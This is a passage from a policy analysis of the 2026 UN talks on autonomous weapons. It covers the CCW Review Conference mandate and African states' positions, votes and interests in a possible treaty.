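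- measures to reduce risks over a system's life, and to keep people accountable.

The other parties only partly met the African Group's request not to weaken the core of the June text. France said the report still combined prohibitions with regulations, but Austria complained that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared. Panama regretted the loss of ethical considerations and of practical guidance on applying human judgment and control. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) also says that the report understated the progress made but was a good enough foundation for negotiations.

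The count of supporters predates these cuts. By September, Automated Decision Research had counted 76 states in favour of negotiating on the text, 70 of them parties to the convention. These states had endorsed versions dating from between May 2025 and the start of the final session. None had endorsed the shorter text that the expert group then adopted, although many presumably preferred it to nothing.

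The report recommended that the Review Conference endorse the elements, "without prejudice to the result of future discussions", and decide by consensus how the group should continue its work. It did not recommend negotiations, the African Group's main request, so that decision was left to the November meeting.

South Africa, which had aligned itself with Algeria's statement, repeated the request in the preparatory committee, asking for "a clear negotiating mandate" after more than a decade of talks. Russia also wanted a new mandate, but one that kept the group a forum for discussion. The United States asked for several more years, with more meetings and with subgroups on legal and technical issues.

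In October, seven states formally proposed negotiating a protocol in 2027, over 25 days of meetings. They were Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). No African state co-sponsored the proposal, although the African Group had asked for a negotiating mandate of this kind six weeks earlier.

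### The Review Conference

Russia held up proceedings in a dispute over observers' rights when the conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). But most delegations wanted a treaty. Halfway through the week, the Stop Killer Robots campaign announced in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* that 98 states supported one.

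Under the consensus rule this majority had to bargain with the states that objected. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, traces how the proposed mandate shrank:

| Time | Proposed mandate |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | The same, with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate" |
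| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" |
| Friday night | An instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

The final decision was to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Løvold blames both Russia and the United States for weakening the text during the week, but says the final objections, to "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", came from Russia. Løvold favours a treaty, and parts of this account of closed meetings rest on what delegates said in the corridors. Other reports differ in emphasis. Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) stresses Russia's opposition, while *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with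 minimal consensus*, a Swiss report reposted by Ziegler (2026), names the United States among the states that opposed a mandate for binding rules.

The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the result a significant step forward. That view has some merit, because the previous mandate was to formulate elements of an instrument and the new one is to write the instrument itself, with 2028 as the target. But the parties have not decided whether the instrument will be binding, and any one of them can still block it. Measured against Algeria's August statement, the African Group got continued work on a text but not negotiations. The mandate also no longer mentions the combination of prohibitions and restrictions that the group had considered particularly important.

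Løvold's account of the final night mentions no African delegation. African governments may have worked in private, but they were not visibly among those who drafted or blocked the compromises.

### Staying in the CCW or leaving it

The result revived an old dispute over where to negotiate. Løvold concludes that states which want to protect people from these weapons must now act outside the CCW. Two months earlier, South Africa had warned the preparatory committee against this. It called the CCW "the most appropriate and credible framework" and argued that talks in several forums would deepen divisions, because a single process keeps together states with different security interests and technology.

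South Africa and Russia both wanted to keep discussions in the CCW, and Russia considers discussion anywhere else counterproductive. But South Africa wanted the talks to produce a treaty, while Russia wanted them simply to continue. India gave the best reason for staying, which is that the convention includes the major military powers, whose weapons a treaty would most need to cover. The case for leaving is that these same powers can veto a treaty there. South Africa made its argument before the November conference, and the outcome has weakened that argument.

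In its August 2026 briefing, *Taking the next step, protecting humanity*, Stop Killer Robots took a more flexible view. It argued that starting negotiations matters more than the route, and that one year of negotiations would be enough. It also described how states could use Article 8 of the convention to get around the consensus rule. Any party can send the UN Secretary-General a written proposal for a new protocol. The Secretary-General then asks all the parties for their views, and if a majority agrees (currently at least 65), a negotiating conference follows. Every state could take part, including those outside the convention.

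This procedure would suit the African Group especially well. Nigeria, Egypt and Ghana could join the negotiations as full participants, and South Africa could argue that the work had stayed within the CCW. The procedure also appears to have enough support, since 70 parties favour negotiations, five more than the required majority. Support fell far short of that majority until the African Group joined in March 2026.

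Some of the 70 states might still refuse, because they endorsed negotiations under the CCW's normal consensus procedure, and overriding Russia and the United States is a bigger step. A majority could convene the conference, but the participants would then have to settle how to take decisions, and they might choose consensus again. In its August statement, Algeria asked the Review Conference for a mandate and did not mention Article 8 or any other alternative.

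## Do African states agree with one another?

African governments broadly agree that autonomous weapons need new international rules, and none openly opposes a treaty, but some have committed themselves further than others. At least ten have asked for a ban or a binding instrument in their own name or with a small group of states. Most of the others have only voted at the UN in New York or let the African Group speak for them. Mali voted against a General Assembly resolution on the subject in 2023, and Burundi voted against one in 2025.

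### Counting the supporters

In August 2026 Stop Killer Robots told governments that 130 countries supported a legally binding instrument. The figure comes from its monitoring project, Automated Decision Research. The project counts every state that has expressed "general support" at any time since monitoring began, so a statement from years ago seems to count as much as a recent one.

The figure is a world total, and Africa's share depends on what counts as a national position. If a statement by the African Group commits every member, all 54 African states have supported a binding instrument since 2018. If only statements made by a government alone or in a small group count, the documented number is about ten. Eight of these are the African states on Human Rights Watch's 2020 list of countries wanting a ban: Algeria, Djibouti, Egypt, Ghana, Morocco, Namibia, Uganda and Zimbabwe. The other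 two are Sierra Leone and South Africa. Ten is a minimum, since other governments may have spoken in meetings that left little public record.

Stop Killer Robots (2024) summarised the views that states sent to Secretary-General Guterres, but warned that its summaries "cannot and do not reflect the full breadth and nuance" of each position.

No African state is on the monitoring project's list of opponents. *The Political Landscape* (2025), a guide from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of artificial intelligence, gives the project's figures for 195 countries in April 2025: 129 in favour, 12 against and 54 undecided. The twelve opponents are mostly military powers and their allies, such as Russia, the United States, India and Israel. The project therefore counts any African government missing from its list of supporters as undecided. Such a government may disagree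 internally, but it could equally have a small foreign ministry where nobody handles the subject.

The project also counts 76 states as ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text. Some of them have never explicitly supported a legal instrument, so the 76 are not simply the most committed of the 130. The count includes states that joined Brazil's joint statement. In August 2026, 47 countries supported the updated version, and only four of them were new to the position. African parties to the CCW did not need to join Brazil's statement to take the same view, because Algeria expressed it for all of them at the same session. A missing African signature therefore does not indicate dissent, although signing would have shown that a government had considered the question for itself.

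### Votes at the General Assembly

Votes are better evidence of national positions in one respect, because each government casts its own. The first two rows of the table come from the United Nations (UN) voting records for 2023 and 2024, which list every country. The third comes from the UN's *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, which names only the states that voted against or abstained. The fourth draws on an analysis by Rahel Hassen of the Institute for Security Studies (ISS), published by allAfrica in November 2026.

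| Vote | World result (for, against, abstaining) | African votes for | African votes against | African abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023, General Assembly | 152, 4, 11 | 39 | Mali | Madagascar, Niger, South Sudan |
| December 2024, General Assembly | 166, 3, 15 | 51 | None | None |
| December 2025, General Assembly | 164, 6, 7 | At most 53 | Burundi | None |
| October 2026, First Committee | 163, 5, 9 | At most 52 | None | Burundi, Republic of the Congo |

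The 2026 result is from the committee stage and could still change when the full Assembly votes. In 2025 the committee adopted its draft with 156 votes, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025), and the draft then received 164 votes in the full Assembly.

Nearly all African states voted for the second resolution in 2024. Twelve of them, including Mali, Niger and Madagascar, had not voted for the first. No African state abstained in 2024, while six eastern European states did, including Poland and Ukraine.

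Eleven African states did not vote in 2023, and three did not in 2024. Missing a vote is weak evidence of a state's position, since Sierra Leone was one of the eleven even though it had co-sponsored the resolution and was about to host the Freetown conference. The positions of Benin, São Tomé and Príncipe and South Sudan are harder to determine because none of them voted for either resolution, though Benin had spoken for the African Group in Geneva in 2018.

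Mali and Niger both voted against the first draft resolution in committee on 1 November 2023 (United Nations, *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, 2023). By December Niger had switched to abstaining. Their reasons are unknown, but Russia, which also voted no, gave its own in committee (UN General Assembly, *First Committee 28th meeting*, 2023). It considered the draft an attempt to undermine the CCW expert group by moving the subject to New York. It also argued that autonomous weapons can make fewer errors than human operators and are useful against terrorists. The second argument might well appeal to military governments fighting insurgents in the Sahel. But Mali and Niger were not simply following Russia, since both voted yes a year later, when Russia again voted no.

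### What a vote in favour is worth

A government can vote for one of these resolutions without wanting a treaty, as the United States did in 2023. Its delegate told the committee that "the time is not right to begin negotiating a legally binding instrument" and that Washington would not support any process that competed with the CCW. The United States could still vote yes because the resolution's main practical effect was to have Guterres collect states' views in a report.

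Other opponents of a treaty voted the same way. The Future of Life Institute names twelve opponents, five of which supported the December 2024 resolution: Australia, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In October 2026 the committee's draft, L.37, won 163 votes, while the campaign's project counts 130 states as supporters of a treaty. At least 33 governments therefore voted for the draft without having called for a treaty, and some of them may be African.

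The 2025 resolution treated negotiations as a later step, whereas L.37 calls on the CCW's parties to negotiate additional rules, according to Hassen. A vote for L.37 is better evidence that a state supports negotiations than a vote in favour in 2023 was. It still isn't evidence that the state supports a binding result, because states continue to disagree over the legal form. The United States voted against the 2025 and 2026 resolutions.

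Three African states co-sponsored L.37: Egypt, Nigeria and Sierra Leone. Sponsorship is stronger evidence of a state's position than a vote, because a sponsor puts its name to the text before the outcome is known.

### Five governments

Sierra Leone has been the most active African state. In 2021 it spoke at the CCW for eleven states that wanted a binding instrument to prohibit autonomous weapons and asked for "an inclusive approach" to adopting one. Its arguments mostly reflect the concerns of a small country. Lansana Gberie, its ambassador in Geneva, told Ighobor that a new arms race could take money away from peacebuilding and development. In Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025), Foreign Minister Timothy Kabba says all UN members should help write the rules "regardless of size or technological capability".

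**Egypt** was the first African state to take a position. At the CCW's first expert meeting on the subject, in 2014, it became the third country to advocate a ban, according to *The Political Landscape*. It wanted a treaty to prohibit the development and manufacture of autonomous weapons and to regulate any that already existed. After Egypt voted for the 2023 draft, its delegate told the committee that an algorithm must not be "in full control" of decisions to kill or harm people, and that humans must remain responsible for lethal force whatever the weapon. This wording is looser than the campaign's standard of meaningful human control, because a system that gave a person only a nominal part in the decision would not be in "full control" but would still fail that standard.

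Nigeria's position is clearer from its actions than from its arguments. It voted for the 2023 and 2024 resolutions and co-sponsored L.37. It is only an observer at the CCW, so it has a practical reason to sponsor texts in the General Assembly, where it can vote.

**South Africa** did not join the early calls for a ban, but its position on the legal form of an agreement has been consistent. At the CCW's Sixth Review Conference in December 2021, it warned against an instrument that "is of a political nature only" and wanted any agreement to be capable of becoming binding. In October 2026, it called for a global treaty covering military artificial intelligence as well as autonomous weapons (Patel, 2026, *SA calls for global treaty to regulate military AI and autonomous weapons*). Such a treaty would have a much wider scope, since military AI includes software that only advises people or sorts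 intelligence.

In the expert group's 2026 talks, South Africa also proposed adding the words "positively identify" to the characterisation of the weapons. In military usage, positive identification means establishing with reasonable certainty what a target is. The placement of these words matters because if the definition covered only systems that positively identify their targets, a cruder device that fires at any heat source might fall outside the rules.

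Burundi has been the most reluctant. It voted for the 2023 and 2024 resolutions, voted against the 2025 one, and abstained in October 2026. On the day it voted against the 2025 resolution, it also opposed a resolution on artificial intelligence in the military domain and another on keeping humans in control of nuclear command systems. The Central African Republic also opposed the nuclear resolution, but not the other two. North Korea, Israel, Russia and the United States voted against all three. This pattern suggests that Burundi was following a general position on military AI, or siding with chosen diplomatic partners, more than objecting specifically to a treaty on autonomous weapons. The UN's account of the meeting contains no explanation from Burundi.

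Burundi's case also shows that a group statement can reveal little about a member's position. Burundi is a party to the CCW, so Algeria was also speaking for Burundi when it asked for negotiations on 31 August 2026. Two months later Burundi abstained on a draft that asked for much the same thing. Hassen nonetheless calls the abstention a positive shift from the earlier vote against, which is a fair but limited description. The Republic of the Congo, which voted yes in 2023 and 2024, moved in the opposite direction.

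### Is there a common African position?

African states do not yet have a common position on autonomous weapons that the African Union has adopted and its members defend in negotiations. The African Group's statements come closest, but its Geneva statements do not cover every African state, and the group does not ask for a treaty in the statements it makes in New York.

The African Union's Peace and Security Council, a body of fifteen member states that deals with conflicts on the continent, discussed the misuse of artificial intelligence in conflict at its 1267th meeting, on 20 March 2025. It asked for a common African position and an African charter on AI. In the communiqué of its 1339th meeting, it called for governance frameworks that comply with international humanitarian law and establish meaningful human control, the campaign's central term. But the Council was addressing AI in general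 rather than autonomous weapons in particular, and its call for frameworks leaves open whether a treaty should prohibit any weapon.

In Resolution 473 of 2021, the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights decided to study the effects of artificial intelligence, robotics and other new technologies on human rights in Africa. It also called for meaningful human control. Like the Commission's General Comment No. 3, the resolution guides governments but is not an agreement among them.

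All three institutions accept the principle of human control, which commits governments to less than any other part of the debate. A common position would have to settle harder questions, such as whether to prohibit weapons that target people. Hassen suggests that African delegations support the two prohibitions that the International Committee of the Red Cross has proposed, one on weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand or predict and the other on weapons designed or used to apply force against people. The second goes beyond anything the African Group asked for in August 2026. Governments at war with insurgents would also find it harder to accept than the first, because they mostly target people rather than tanks or aircraft.

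### Potential victims and potential buyers

Hassen bases her case for a treaty on a comparison with cluster munitions and on the civilian deaths that drones already cause. She cites the UN Human Rights Office's finding that drones killed over 1,630 civilians in Sudan between January and October 2026. She also cites a 2022 strike in Ethiopia's Tigray region that killed at least 57 civilians, and attacks in Somalia that killed 23 in 2024, 14 of them children.

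She acknowledges that these incidents "do not establish autonomous targeting". This matters because, if people chose the targets, a treaty on autonomous weapons would not have made any of these attacks illegal, and the deaths are as much an argument for enforcing the existing law of war as for a new treaty. The drone figures still show that armed forces in Africa already use imported technology in ways that kill many civilians, and it is reasonable to fear that less human involvement would make this worse. The comparison with cluster munitions is strongest on Africa's dependence on foreign suppliers. It is weaker on the harm itself, because much of the damage from cluster munitions comes from bomblets that fail to explode and stay in the ground, and autonomous weapons have no comparable record of harm on the continent.

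Governments fighting insurgents see the same technology as something to buy. In late 2023 Ethiopia's army chief, Birhanu Jula, defended his country's drones on state television: "We purchased them for battle, not to parade them in the media." He denied that the air force targets civilians. *Deadly skies* (Zelalem 2025) finds that African governments have little incentive to show restraint, and that Turkey and Russia have gained influence while drone strikes have caused friction with Western partners. Ethiopia voted for the UN resolutions on autonomous weapons in both 2023 and 2024. Remotely piloted drones are not autonomous weapons, so these votes were consistent with Ethiopia's drone use and did not require it to give anything up.

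African governments have understandable reasons to buy more autonomous systems. Defence Watch Africa's *Autonomous Weapons Governance Is Africa’s Test* (2026) lists long borders, insecurity at sea, illegal mining, terrorism and overstretched forces. Software can search images for unusual movements, and automatic defences can stop an incoming drone faster than a soldier can react. A treaty that required a person to approve every interception would therefore meet resistance even from governments that dislike killer robots. Defence Watch Africa would instead ask whether human judgement is informed and timely, and whether someone is accountable for the result. By that test, an automatic defence over an isolated base could be acceptable, but an armed system searching a crowded district for suspected insurgents would not be.

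But buyers also have reasons to want rules. A government that imports such a system may depend on the supplier for software updates, satellite links and target-recognition data. The supplier can withdraw this support in a diplomatic dispute. Recognition software may also fail in dust, heat or poor light, and emergency purchases leave little time to test it. Hassen proposes that buyers require suppliers to disclose targeting functions and test results, and that buyers reassess a system whenever its software changes. A single African defence ministry has little power to insist on this. An international rule requiring exporters to disclose this information would help both the ministry and civilians, so disclosure is a more promising subject for a common African position than a ban on buying.
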